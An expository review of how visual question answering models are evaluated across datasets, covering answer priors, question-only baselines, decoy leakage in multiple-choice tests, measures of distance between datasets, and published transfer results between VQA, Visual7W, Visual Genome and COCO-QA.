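# Cross-dataset evaluation of visual question answering models and the shortcuts it reveals

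## How visual question answering is tested, and how a model can pass without looking

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) gives the example of a photograph of a brown bear sitting in a cardboard box. One question is "What is the large container made of?", and the answer is "cardboard". Others ask which animal is in the box, or whether there is a bag to the right of the green door. To answer any such question, a system would have to recognize objects, name their properties, count them and track their positions. For this reason, *Visual Question Answering* (Kafle and Kanan, 2016), an early review, describes the task as a kind of Turing test for vision, provided the benchmarks are good enough to support that claim.

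Researchers usually train a model on one part of a dataset and score it on held-out questions from the same dataset. This is an in-dataset test, which papers call IID ("independent and identically distributed"). In a cross-dataset test, which papers call OOD ("out of distribution"), they score the model on a dataset it wasn't trained on, with no further training. Accuracy is often much lower on the cross-dataset test. Understanding why it might be lower requires knowing what the datasets contain, how answers are scored, and how well a model can score without the image.

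### The datasets

Eight datasets recur in this literature. VQA v1 (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015, *VQA*) set the pattern. Later papers usually cite it under the name of a co-author, Stanislaw Antol. Paid crowd workers looked at a photograph and wrote a question meant to stump a "smart robot" but easy for any human who could see the picture. Ten other workers then answered it. VQA v2 (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016, *Making the V in VQA Matter*) keeps these questions and pairs them with additional images. Crowd workers also wrote the questions for Visual Genome and its multiple-choice subset, Visual7W. In *Visual7W*, Zhu, Groth and colleagues (2015) ruled out yes/no questions, hoping to get more complex ones.

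Software wrote the questions in three other datasets. Ren, Kiros and Zemel (2015), in *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering*, made COCO-QA by turning captions into questions, so that "A man is riding a horse" becomes "What is the man riding?" GQA's questions come from sentence templates filled in from a list of the objects in each photograph and the relations between them. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) generates questions in much the same way for computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The questions in VizWiz, described in *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018), instead come from blind people who photographed something with a phone and asked about it aloud. Because the askers could not check their pictures, 28.63 percent of the questions cannot be answered from the image.

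| Dataset | Images | Who wrote the questions | Answer format | Yes/no share | Questions | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v1 | COCO | Crowd workers | Open, ten reference answers; also 18 options | 38% | 614,163 | Agrawal and colleagues |
| VQA v2 | COCO | Crowd workers (v1 questions) | Open, ten reference answers | about 41% | about 1.1 million | Goyal and colleagues |
| Visual7W | COCO | Crowd workers | Four options | none | 327,939 | Zhu and colleagues |
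| Visual Genome | COCO and Flickr | Crowd workers | Open, one reference answer | none | 1,773,258 | Kafle and Kanan |
| COCO-QA | COCO | Software, from captions | One word, one reference answer | none | 117,684 | Ren and colleagues |
| GQA | Visual Genome | Software, from templates | Open, one reference answer | about 47%, counting either/or questions | 22 million; 1.7 million after balancing | Hudson and Manning |
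| CLEVR | Rendered shapes | Software, from templates | Open, one computed answer | existence and comparison questions only | 999,968 | Johnson and colleagues |
| VizWiz | Phone photographs by blind people | The photographers, aloud | Open, ten reference answers | 5% | 31,173 | Gurari and colleagues |

The VQA v2 and GQA shares are estimates, chosen so that the average of the published accuracies by question type, weighted by these shares, matches the published overall accuracy.

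Six of the eight datasets draw on overlapping pools of photographs. One of these pools is COCO (Common Objects in Context), Microsoft's collection of 328,000 photographs. Visual Genome combines COCO images with others from the photo site Flickr, GQA reuses Visual Genome's images, and the 47,300 images in Visual7W belong to both COCO and Visual Genome. So when a model trained on VQA v2 is tested on Visual Genome, the kind of image hardly changes, but the questions and expected answers do. Only CLEVR and VizWiz use a different kind of image.

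### How an answer earns its mark

When a question has one reference answer, the model's answer is scored by exact match. It scores 1 if it is the same string as the reference after light text clean-up, and 0 otherwise. Multiple choice is simpler because the model picks either the right option or a wrong one, usually called a decoy.

Ten reference answers need another rule, because people word things differently and sometimes disagree. VQA v1 introduced the one that is still standard:

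accuracy = min(1, number of annotators who gave that answer / 3)

Suppose ten people write down what color a wall is, and seven write "white", two write "off-white" and one writes "tan". A model that answers "white" scores min(1, 7/3) = 1. "Off-white" scores 2/3, "tan" scores 1/3, and "cream" scores 0 because nobody wrote it, even if it is a reasonable answer.

In practice the scores differ slightly because Agrawal and colleagues average the formula over the ten possible groups of nine annotators, to put machines on the same footing as human annotators. "Off-white" then has two matches in eight of the groups and one match in the other two, which averages to 0.6. One match scores 0.3, three score 0.9, and four or more get full marks. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) therefore write the rule as min(1, 0.3 × matches) in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*.

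The rule rewards agreement with a few annotators, which is not quite the same as being right. Kafle and Kanan cite the VQA v1 question "Would you like to fly in that?", to which four annotators said yes and six said no. Both answers get full marks, so a model can't get the question wrong as long as it answers yes or no. Because the rule measures agreement, even people who see the image reach only 83.30 percent on VQA v1, which is a more sensible ceiling than 100 percent.

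### Classification models and generative models

A classification model picks its answer from a fixed list. The best model in the 2015 VQA paper is typical. An image-recognition network turns the photograph into a vector of 4,096 numbers, and a recurrent network processes the question word by word and produces a second vector. The model converts both to vectors of 1,024 numbers, multiplies them element by element, and passes the product to a classifier. The classifier assigns a probability to each of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data, and the model outputs the most probable one. Those 1,000 answers cover 82.67 percent of the answers in the training and validation data, so the model cannot produce about one in six answers, however well it processes the image.

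Later answer lists are longer, but coverage still depends on the dataset. In the 2022 study by Agrawal and colleagues, 3,129 answers cover 98 percent of the VQA v2 questions, while 3,449 answers cover only 77 percent of those in Visual Genome, where fewer answers are single words. A classification model's maximum achievable accuracy is the best score it could get on a test set given its answer list. This limit matters most when the list comes from one dataset and the questions from another.

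A generative model writes its answer word by word instead of choosing from a fixed list, so it can produce an answer that never occurred in its VQA training data. It can also give a correct answer in a form that no annotator used, in which case exact-match scoring gives it no credit. Generative and classification models both go back to 2015, but classification dominated for years, partly because most answers are so short. Today's vision-language models, which train on images and text together and usually contain a large language model, generate their answers.

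### Answer priors as a shortcut

A shortcut is a regularity that yields correct answers in one dataset without the visual understanding the questions are meant to test. The simplest example is the answer prior, which is how often each answer occurs in the training data, either overall or for a given type of question. Goyal and colleagues report that in VQA v1, "tennis" is the correct answer to 41 percent of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" is correct for 39 percent of those that begin "How many". A model that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest, scores 87 percent on those questions.

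Some of this skew reflects the real world. Kafle and Kanan found 73 instances of "What color are the trees?" in the dataset, and the majority answer was green for 70 of them. The rest comes from how people wrote the questions. The workers could see the picture as they wrote, and people rarely think to ask about a clock tower when they see a street without one. As a result, "yes" is the answer to 98 percent of the questions that begin "Is there a clock".

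It is easy to say what such a prior is worth. Sort the questions into types, and let P(t) be the share of type t and P(a|t) the share of answer a within that type. Under exact match, a rule that always gives the commonest answer for the type scores

Σ P(t) × max P(a|t),

where the sum runs over types and the maximum over answers. Splitting the types more finely can never lower this sum, as long as the shares hold in the test data too. A network that reads the whole question can in effect split them very finely indeed.

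The baselines in the 2015 paper follow this progression. The table gives percent accuracy on the open-ended questions about photographs. The machine and human rows come from different portions of the VQA v1 test data.

| Who or what answers | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Commonest answer for the question type | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
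| Network with the question only | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Network with the image only | 28.13 | 64.01 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| Network with question and image | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |
| People with the question only | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
| People with question and image | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |

The third row is the blind score, the accuracy of a model that gets the question but no image. Adding the image raises accuracy by only about 7 points, and nearly all of the gain comes from the "other" questions. On yes/no and number questions, the gain is about 2 points. Agrawal and colleagues also report a breakdown by question type, in which adding image features lowered accuracy on "How many" questions from 43.78 to 40.33.

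A person who can't see the image and has only common sense to rely on scores about 10 points lower than the blind network. Wording may explain some of the gap, because the network, unlike the person, has learned how annotators phrase their answers. But the network also leads by almost 11 points on yes/no questions, where wording hardly matters, so it has presumably learned something about this dataset beyond what is generally true of the world.

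A blind score of 50 does not mean that the full model ignores the image half of the time. It measures how many marks are on offer to a model that does. (Blind scores of current models are a separate matter, with its own literature.)

### Pairing images to weaken the prior

Evening out how often each answer appears does not remove the shortcut, because particular questions are still linked to particular answers. Ren and colleagues removed overly frequent answers from COCO-QA, which cut the most common answer from 24.98 percent of the test set to 7.30 percent. Guessing the most frequent answer for each of the four question types then scored 7.30 percent, but a simple model given only the question still scored 37.52 percent, compared with 55.92 percent for one that also had the image. Goyal and colleagues argue that P(A|Q), the distribution of answers given the question, has to become more even,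 rather than P(A), the overall distribution.

Their remedy, VQA v2, pairs a question with two similar photographs that call for different answers. For each photograph, question and answer in VQA v1, a worker saw the 24 photographs that a recognition network rated most similar. The worker was asked to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, and ten new workers then answered the question for that photograph. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one pair, in which the question "What color is the fire hydrant?" goes with photographs of a red hydrant and a black one. A blind model must give the same answer for both photographs, so it gets at least one wrong.

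The pairing is incomplete. The workers found no suitable picture among the 24 for 22 percent of the questions, often because the concept was rare, such as bananas that are not yellow. For about 9 percent, the new majority answer matched the old one. Hudson and Manning also object that the method leaves the answers to open questions (those not answered by yes or no) largely unbalanced.

Models trained on VQA v1 scored moderately lower on v2. A question-only model scored 48.21 percent on v1 and 41.40 on v2. MCB, the strongest model with access to the image and the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, fell from 60.36 to 54.22, and its accuracy on yes/no questions fell by almost 11 points. Goyal and colleagues take these drops as confirmation that the models had exploited language priors. This must be true of the question-only model, since harder images cannot affect a model that does not see them.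 MCB's drop may also have a second cause, because v2 requires it to distinguish between photographs that are similar by design. Even when trained on all of v2, a question-only model still scored 43.01 percent.

Writing questions from templates allows tighter control over the distribution of answers. For CLEVR, Johnson and colleagues resampled the questions until the answers within each question family were roughly uniform. Blind models then did no better than chance on questions about an object's attributes, scoring about 50 percent on size, which has two possible values, and 12.5 percent on color, which has eight. Hudson and Manning deliberately balanced GQA less strictly to keep some real-world tendencies in the answers. Their blind model scores 41.07 percent, while the best model given the image scores 54.06 percent.

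### Why held-out questions cannot expose a shared shortcut

An ordinary in-dataset test would not reveal that a model relies on any of these priors. The held-out questions are new to the model, but they come from the same workers, who followed the same instructions and looked at the same kind of photographs. If "tennis" is the correct answer to 41 percent of the sport questions in the training data, it will be correct for about 41 percent of them in the test data. Held-out questions do expose a model that has only memorized its training examples. But a model can still pass by using patterns that appear in both the training and test data, and its score doesn't show whether it used the image. Researchers can address this by re-splitting the data so that the priors differ between training and test, as VQA-CP does, or by testing the model on a different dataset.

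Object recognition had already faced this problem. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) complained that some image collections meant to represent the visual world had become "closed worlds unto themselves". They compared popular recognition datasets on several criteria, including cross-dataset generalization, which they tested by training a recognizer of cars or people on one dataset and running it on the others. They also lamented that hardly any papers made such comparisons systematically.

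For VQA, the quantity of interest is the cross-dataset gap, which is a model's accuracy on a test set when trained on that dataset minus its accuracy on the same test set when trained on another. The VQA v2 results show why the test set must stay fixed. When trained on v1, MCB scores 60.36 on the v1 test set and 54.22 on the v2 test set, but guessing scores lower on v2, which may also be visually harder. When trained on an equal amount of v2's balanced data, MCB scores 56.08 on the v2 test set, a gap of 1.86 points. This recovers less than a third of the 6-point drop, so most of the drop reflects how much higher guessing scores on v1.

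## How different the datasets are from one another

The size of a cross-dataset gap depends on how the two datasets differ and how much the model relies on whatever differs. Researchers can study the differences without running a VQA model, for example by training a classifier to tell the datasets apart or by calculating a statistical distance between them.

### Guessing which dataset an example comes from

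Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to identify which of 12 image collections a picture came from, a test they called "Name That Dataset!" It did clearly better than chance, though the task should have been hard if every collection were a fair sample of the visual world. Chao, Hu and Sha (2018) ran the same test on the multiple-choice versions of VQA v1 and Visual7W in *Cross-Dataset Adaptation for Visual Question Answering*.

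Chao and colleagues used a pretrained image-recognition network to turn each photograph into a vector. For the text, they averaged the words' standard word2vec vectors, which have 300 numbers each and are similar for words used in similar ways. A simple network with one hidden layer then predicts the dataset from these vectors. They trained it on 80,000 examples, tuned it on 10,000 and tested it on 40,000, with half of each set from VQA and half from Visual7W. VQA has 17 decoys per question and Visual7W has three, so they kept only three per question from VQA.

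| What the classifier gets | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 50.0% |
| Image | 52.3% |
| Correct answer | 74.7% |
| Question | 76.3% |
| Question and correct answer | 79.8% |
| Decoys | 95.8% |
| Question, correct answer and decoys | 97.5% |

These accuracies translate into a measure of overlap. When half of the examples come from each dataset, the best possible classifier scores

accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2,

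where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. A trained network may fall short of the best possible one, so its accuracy only gives a minimum for TV. That minimum is 0.05 for the images, 0.53 for the questions and 0.92 for the decoys. The true figure for the questions could well be higher, since averaging the word vectors throws away the order of the words.

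Both datasets use COCO photographs, which explains the image result. Much of the answer result may come from yes/no questions, which make up 38 percent of VQA v1 and which Visual7W excludes. A classifier that assigned every "yes" or "no" to VQA and everything else to Visual7W would be right about nearly all the Visual7W examples and 38 percent of the VQA ones, for an average of about 69 percent.

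Chao and colleagues therefore removed the yes/no questions and trained the classifier again. Its accuracy fell from 76.3 to 69.7 percent when it was given only the question, and from 79.8 to 73.8 percent when it was given the question and the correct answer. They suggest that the remaining accuracy reflects phrasing, such as length or vocabulary. But phrasing is probably not the whole explanation, because the datasets still differ in their mix of question types. For example, VQA has few questions that begin with "When".

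The decoys make the dataset easy to identify because the two teams produced them differently. People wrote all three decoys for each Visual7W question. Each VQA question has 17 decoys, typically three written by people, four random answers from elsewhere in the dataset, and ten from a fixed set of very common answers. If Chao and colleagues picked three of these at random, about 95 percent of their VQA examples contained at least one answer from the fixed set. The near-perfect score therefore mostly reflects how the multiple-choice tests were built. It doesn't apply to open-ended tests, which have no decoys and for which the relevant figures are 70 to 80 percent.

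More recent benchmarks are easier to tell apart, even without decoys. Suzuki and Ozawa (2025), in *Resampling Benchmark for Efficient Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a linear classifier to identify which of 11 open-ended benchmarks an example came from. The classifier was right 75.7 percent of the time using only the image, 90.0 percent using only the question, 89.3 percent using only the answer and 99.3 percent using all three, compared with about 9 percent for guessing. Most of these benchmarks cover a special domain or task, such as reading scanned documents, so the image is now a strong clue too.

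A classifier can learn to tell datasets apart, but its accuracy doesn't show which clues it used. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, found that a modern network could identify which of three huge web collections a picture came from 84.7 percent of the time, compared with 45.4 percent for people. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, trace much of this to image size. The collections contain pictures of different sizes, and resizing them all to the same dimensions leaves faint traces of the original size. When given meaningless computer-made textures of 100 by 100 pixels, such classifiers assigned 75 to 83 percent of them to DataComp, the collection where that size is most common.

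None of these collections is a VQA dataset. Image size can't matter much for VQA and Visual7W, where the images were almost no help in identifying the dataset, but it could account for some of the 75.7 percent that Suzuki and Ozawa obtained from images.

### Distances between nine datasets

A classifier's accuracy depends partly on how well it was trained. Zhang, Maidment and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-robust VQA with diverse datasets and methods but no target labels*, instead calculated the distances between datasets directly. They compared the eight datasets described earlier and VQA Abstract, the part of the original VQA dataset that asks about clip-art scenes.

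Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel, k, a function that scores how similar two examples are. Zhang and colleagues use the RBF kernel, which is 1 for identical examples and falls toward 0 as they move apart:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With x and x′ drawn from the first dataset and y and y′ from the second,

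MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

In words, it is the similarity within each dataset minus twice the similarity between them. Suppose that two questions from dataset A have an average similarity of 0.6, two from dataset B 0.5, and one from each 0.3. The result is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5. If the two datasets had the same distribution, all three averages would be equal and the result would be 0. (Zhang and colleagues print the right-hand side as MMD itself, although strictly it is the square.)

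They sampled 10,000 images and 10,000 questions per dataset. For images, they used the output of two layers of the recognition network ResNet-101: an early layer, which responds to simple features such as texture, and the final layer, which is closer to what the picture shows. For questions, they used an embedding from BERT, a pretrained language model, as a proxy for meaning. They also measured 20 features of syntax and style, such as length and the number of prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions. The table gives each dataset's distances from VQA v2.

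| Dataset | Image, final layer | Image, early layer | Question, meaning | Question, syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Visual Genome | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Visual7W | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| GQA | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| COCO-QA | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| VizWiz | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| VQA Abstract | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
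| CLEVR | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.81 |

The images in CLEVR (rendered shapes), VQA Abstract (clip art) and VizWiz (phone photographs taken by blind people) predictably differ from one another and from those in the other six datasets, which are nearly indistinguishable. The datasets with the most distinctive questions are CLEVR and COCO-QA, whose questions were written by software. VQA Abstract and VQA v2 have very different images, but their questions are almost the same.

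GQA is as close to VQA v2 in meaning as Visual7W is, but about twice as far from it in syntax. The way GQA's questions were generated explains this. According to Hudson and Manning, 274 of its 524 sentence patterns are VQA v1 questions with the specific words removed. Software then fills the gaps with descriptions such as "the apple to the left of the white refrigerator", which add length and prepositions that a person typing a question would rarely use.

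How the datasets rank by distance from VQA v2 can depend on the features used. GQA is closer to VQA v2 than VizWiz is in meaning (0.06 against 0.10) but farther away in syntax (0.35 against 0.28). CLEVR and COCO-QA are about equally far from VQA v2 in meaning, but CLEVR is nearly twice as far in syntax. Values can be compared only within a column, because the typical size of an MMD value depends on the features and on σ. CLEVR's values of 0.54 for images and 0.17 for questions therefore don't show that its images differ more from VQA v2's than its questions do.

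### How many answers the datasets share

Zhang and colleagues count how many distinct answers VQA v2, GQA and Visual Genome share, but they do not calculate distances for answers.

| Dataset | Distinct answers | Share found in neither of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 29,320 | 52% |
| GQA | 1,842 | 1% |
| Visual Genome | 183,095 | 92% |

Only 1,652 answers occur in all three datasets. Almost all of GQA's small vocabulary also appears in the others, since its software can only use words from its list of objects, properties and relations. Visual Genome has so many unique answers because its annotators often wrote phrases, and two people rarely choose the same phrase.

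Counting distinct answers overstates how much the datasets differ in use, because most of those answers are rare. GQA's vocabulary includes only about 6 percent of the distinct answers in VQA v2. Yet Hudson and Manning report that it covers 70.6 percent of VQA answers, which makes sense only if common answers such as "yes" and "white" are counted every time they occur.

Differences in common answers matter most to classification models, which can only choose from a list of those answers. Gurari and colleagues found that only 824 of the 3,000 most frequent answers in VizWiz were among the top 3,000 in VQA v2. *Black-box Model Ensembling for Textual and Visual Question Answering via Information Fusion* (2024) reports a similar count, in which the overlap with VQA v2 is 21.6 percent for VizWiz and 32.9 percent for GQA. Such mismatches lower the maximum accuracy a classification model can achieve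 on a new dataset.

Even the answers that datasets share differ in frequency. "Yes" and "no" are the two most common answers in VQA v2, CLEVR and GQA, followed in GQA by "left" and "right". The most common answers in Visual Genome are "1", "white", "2" and "daytime", and the most common in VizWiz is "unanswerable".

### Whether distance predicts lower accuracy

A classifier in the dataset game has to use differences between the datasets, but those differences may not help a VQA model. If the questions in one dataset are longer, for example, their length helps to identify the dataset but need not help to answer them. Differences between datasets therefore make shortcuts possible, and only tests of VQA models can show whether the models use them.

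The distances can also miss an important difference. Zhang and colleagues list seven distributions that could vary between datasets but measure only two, those of the images alone and the questions alone. They do not measure the distribution of answers given the question. VQA v1 and v2 are practically identical in the table, although v2 changed that distribution enough to lower the score of a question-only model trained on v1.

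From their transfer tests, Zhang and colleagues conclude that GQA and Visual Genome are more useful than CLEVR for training a model to answer VQA v2 questions, as the distances would suggest. But one of their two models did better on VQA v2 when trained on CLEVR than when trained on Visual Genome. Differences in answers may also explain this exception, since Visual Genome has no yes/no questions and these make up more than a third of VQA v2.

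Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025), in *FRAMES-VQA*, tested the link between distance and accuracy more directly. They fine-tuned PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google, on VQA v2 (that is, trained it further on that dataset) and scored it on nine other test sets. For distance they used the Mahalanobis distance,

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where z is the embedding of a test example, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the VQA v2 training examples. It measures how far an example lies from the center of the training data, relative to how widely the data spread in that direction. Averaging over a test set gives its distance from VQA v2.

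Here too, the distances depended on the choice of embedding. For the most distant test sets, they rose sharply when measured with PaliGemma's own question embeddings, but much less with embeddings from separate image and language models. The question was more often the unusual part of an example than the image was. Among the examples farthest from the training data when image and question are taken together, 46 percent paired an ordinary image with an unusual question, while only 10 percent paired an unusual image with an ordinary question.

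Accuracy fell as distance increased, with correlations of −0.74 for images, −0.63 for questions and −0.78 for the two together. But the correlations were just as strong for PaliGemma before any fine-tuning on VQA v2, at −0.80, −0.66 and −0.80. Habits learned during fine-tuning cannot explain these earlier correlations. The three most distant test sets require reading text in the image, interpreting photographs taken by blind users, or knowing facts that the image doesn't show, so they are probably harder whatever data a model was trained on.

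The CV-VQA test set breaks the pattern. Its photographs were edited to remove an object that the question is about, which changes the correct answer. It had the smallest distance from VQA v2, yet the fine-tuned model scored 69.36 percent on it, compared with 86.29 percent on VQA v2's validation questions. Huang and colleagues suspect the cause is its small size (4,141 examples) or a flaw in the data. Another possible explanation is that erasing one object barely changes a photograph's embedding, even when the answer depends on that object.

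## Early experiments that trained on one dataset and tested on another

Most early experiments avoided the problem of mismatched answer lists by using multiple-choice questions and a network that takes each option as part of its input. Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, described the simple network that later studies reused. The photograph, the question and one option become vectors in much the same way as in the dataset-guessing experiment. Joined end to end, these form a vector x, from which the network computes

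y = σ(W₂ max(0, W₁x) + b),

where W₁, W₂ and b are learned and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Training pushes y toward 1 for correct answers and toward 0 for decoys. At test time the network scores every option and picks the highest. Because it has no fixed list, it can train on VQA v1 and then take the Visual7W test as it stands.

### From VQA to Visual7W

Jabri and colleagues trained a network on Visual7W, and it scored 67.1 percent on that dataset's questions, higher than several more elaborate models. When they trained it on VQA v1 instead, it scored 53.8 percent on the same questions. Guessing would score 25 percent. They also tried versions that lacked the image or the question.

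| What the network gets | Trained on Visual7W | Trained on VQA v1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options and question | 58.5 | 41.1 | 17.4 |
| Options and image | 63.8 | 29.4 | 34.4 |
| Options, question and image | 67.1 | 53.8 | 13.3 |

Jabri and colleagues thought their transfer score of 53.8 was surprisingly good, since an attention-based model trained on Visual7W itself had scored only 55.6 the year before. The result looks less impressive next to the 52.9 their own network scored when trained on Visual7W with only the answer options, without the image or question.

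When trained and tested on the same dataset, the model given only the options and the image scores only about 3 points lower than when it also reads the question, perhaps because it can pick the option that matches the photograph. That skill should transfer, since both datasets use COCO photographs, but the version trained on VQA scored barely above chance on the other dataset. Jabri and colleagues infer that the two datasets' answers are distributed very differently. VQA may also give a network little chance to learn the skill, because many of its questions call for "yes" or "no", and the photograph alone doesn't show which is correct.

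The loss was uneven across question types. The full network's accuracy fell from 64.5 to 58.7 percent on "What" questions, but from 82.1 to 41.7 percent on "When" questions, which are rare in VQA. Accuracy on "How" questions, many of which ask for a count, fell from 56.4 to 29.1 percent. Some of that loss is due to the network's failure to learn counting from VQA, where it scored only 17.6 percent on number questions, compared with 37.7 percent for a recurrent network.

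Training on VQA was still useful. The network reached 68.5 percent accuracy when it was then fine-tuned on Visual7W, slightly more than with Visual7W alone. Jabri and colleagues suspected that the best models of the time might be those that "cheat" best, and they proposed testing across datasets as another way to evaluate them.

### The same test in both directions

In 2018, Chao and colleagues, whose dataset-guessing experiment had shown how easy Visual7W and VQA v1 are to tell apart, trained nearly the same network on each dataset and tested it on both. They again left out VQA v1's yes/no questions. On Visual7W, the network scored 65.7 percent when trained on Visual7W and 53.4 percent when trained on VQA. On the reduced VQA, it scored 55.6 percent when trained on VQA and only 28.1 percent when trained on Visual7W.

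The first gap, 12.3 points, is close to the 13.3 that Jabri and colleagues found with yes/no questions left in the training data, so those questions can't have been the main cause. The second gap, 27.5 points, is more than twice as large, even though the two datasets are the same.

On the reduced VQA, a network trained on that dataset's answer options alone scored 28.8 percent. In both directions, then, a transferred network that saw the image, the question and the options did about as well as an in-dataset network that saw only the options. Familiarity with a dataset's wrong answers helped about as much as all the information the transferred network could get from the image and the question.

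### Why the wrong options gave the answer away

The answers-only scores come from Chao, Hu and Sha (2017), whose *Being Negative but Constructively* examines how decoys leak the correct answer. They found that the decoys people wrote for Visual7W were rarely the right answer to any question. The 69,817 training questions have 19,503 distinct correct answers, each used as a correct answer about 3.6 times. If the decoys came from the same pool, each of these answers would also appear as a decoy about 10.7 times, but the actual figure is 7.2.

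A simple rule exploits this. For an option C that appeared in training, with K decoys per question, the rule estimates

P(correct | C) = T / (T + D / K),

where T counts how often C was a correct answer and D how often it was a decoy. An option never seen in training gets 0.5. With K = 3, an answer with the average counts gets 3.6 / (3.6 + 2.4) = 0.6. One that has only ever been a decoy gets 0. Choosing the option with the highest value scores 48.73 percent on the test set, almost twice as much as guessing, with no image, no question and no neural network.

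The image can also give away the correct answer without the question, because the people who wrote the decoys saw the question and the correct answer but not the photograph. For "What animal is running?", they might offer "tiger", "lion" and "cat" alongside the correct "dog", when only a dog appears in the photograph. People who saw only the image and the options answered correctly 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 88.4 percent when they also saw the question.

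Chao and colleagues used software to replace the decoys with six new ones per question. Three are correct answers to similar questions about other images, so a model cannot rule them out from the question alone. The other three are correct answers to other questions about the same image, so a model cannot rule them out from the image alone. Since nearly all the decoys are correct answers somewhere in the dataset, a model now gains little from learning which answers are usually decoys. The software also discards candidates that overlap with the correct answer, such as "daytime" for "during the daytime", or that mean nearly the same thing according to a lexical database.

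The table shows how much the shortcuts had contributed to scores on Visual7W. The rebuilt version has seven answer options per question instead of four, so random guessing is right 14.3 percent of the time instead of 25 percent.

| What the network gets (Visual7W) | Original decoys | Rebuilt decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 52.9 | 17.7 |
| Options and image | 62.4 | 23.6 |
| Options and question | 58.2 | 37.8 |
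| Options, question and image | 65.7 | 52.0 |
| People with all three | 88.4 | 84.1 |

The answers-only network fell almost to chance, while people lost only about 4 points, a drop that Chao and colleagues attribute to the longer list of options. But a network given the question and options but no image still scores 37.8, so the repair left some question-to-answer regularities in place.

### What happened to the gaps

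In 2018 Chao and colleagues repeated their transfer tests with the rebuilt decoys. They changed only these wrong options, in both training and testing, and kept the same photographs, questions and correct answers. The chance level also changed, so the last column divides each gap by the difference between a perfect score and the chance level.

| Test set | Decoys | Chance | In-dataset | Cross-dataset | Gap | Gap, corrected for chance |
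|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual7W | Original | 25.0 | 65.7 | 53.4 | 12.3 | 16.4 |
| Visual7W | Rebuilt | 14.3 | 52.0 | 46.1 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| VQA v1 without yes/no | Original | 5.6 | 55.6 | 28.1 | 27.5 | 29.1 |
| VQA v1 without yes/no | Rebuilt | 14.3 | 53.7 | 45.6 | 8.1 | 9.5 |

With or without the correction, more than half of the first gap and about 70 percent of the second disappeared. Differences in how the two teams had created wrong answers accounted for most of the apparent failure to carry visual understanding from one dataset to another.

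The two gaps shrank for different reasons. On Visual7W, the network trained on VQA covered 38 percent of the distance from chance to perfect accuracy with the original decoys and 37 percent with the rebuilt ones. The network trained on Visual7W fell from 54 percent to 44, because the new decoys removed a shortcut that it had been using and that the VQA network had not been exposed to in training.

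On VQA, most of the change was in the transferred network, which rose from 24 to 37 percent. A network trained on Visual7W learns to reject wrong answers that people wrote for a particular question, but most of VQA's decoys are common or random answers, which it was not trained to reject.

*Learning Answer Embeddings for Visual Question Answering* (Hu, Chao and Sha, 2018) supports this explanation with a comparison that keeps the test fixed and changes only the wrong answers used in training. A network trained on Visual7W with its original decoys scored 30.2 percent on Visual Genome, for which the team had built decoys by the automatic procedure. A similar network trained on the same questions, but with a much wider pool of wrong answers, scored 48.4 percent. Visual7W is a subset of Visual Genome, so unfamiliar questions can hardly explain the first network's low score.

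Chao and colleagues also tried a better model, a network that uses the question to weight different parts of the photograph, but most of its advantage over the simple network did not transfer between datasets. On the reduced VQA with rebuilt decoys, it beat the simple network by almost 5 points when both were trained on that dataset (58.6 against 53.7), but by only 1 point when both were trained on Visual7W (46.6 against 45.6).

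### Five datasets

Chao and colleagues then extended the test to Visual Genome, COCO-QA and VQA v2. They used rebuilt decoys throughout and left out the yes/no questions from both versions of VQA. Each column below is one test set, and the in-dataset scores are in bold.

| Trained on | Visual7W | VQA v1 | Visual Genome | COCO-QA | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual7W | **52.0** | 45.6 | 49.1 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
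| VQA v1 | 46.1 | **53.7** | 44.8 | 59.0 | 50.7 |
| Visual Genome | 58.1 | 52.6 | **58.5** | 65.5 | 50.1 |
| COCO-QA | 30.1 | 35.1 | 29.1 | **75.8** | 33.3 |
| VQA v2 | 48.8 | 55.2 | 47.3 | 60.3 | **53.8** |

The columns headed "Within" in the main paper are easy to misread. They give an in-dataset score to compare with each transfer score, but outside the diagonal it comes from a network trained on only one sixteenth of the data. This lowers the in-dataset score for Visual7W from 52.0 to 39.7. Of the 20 transferred networks, 11 beat these reduced-data scores, but only two beat the scores from full training data, which the supplement uses.

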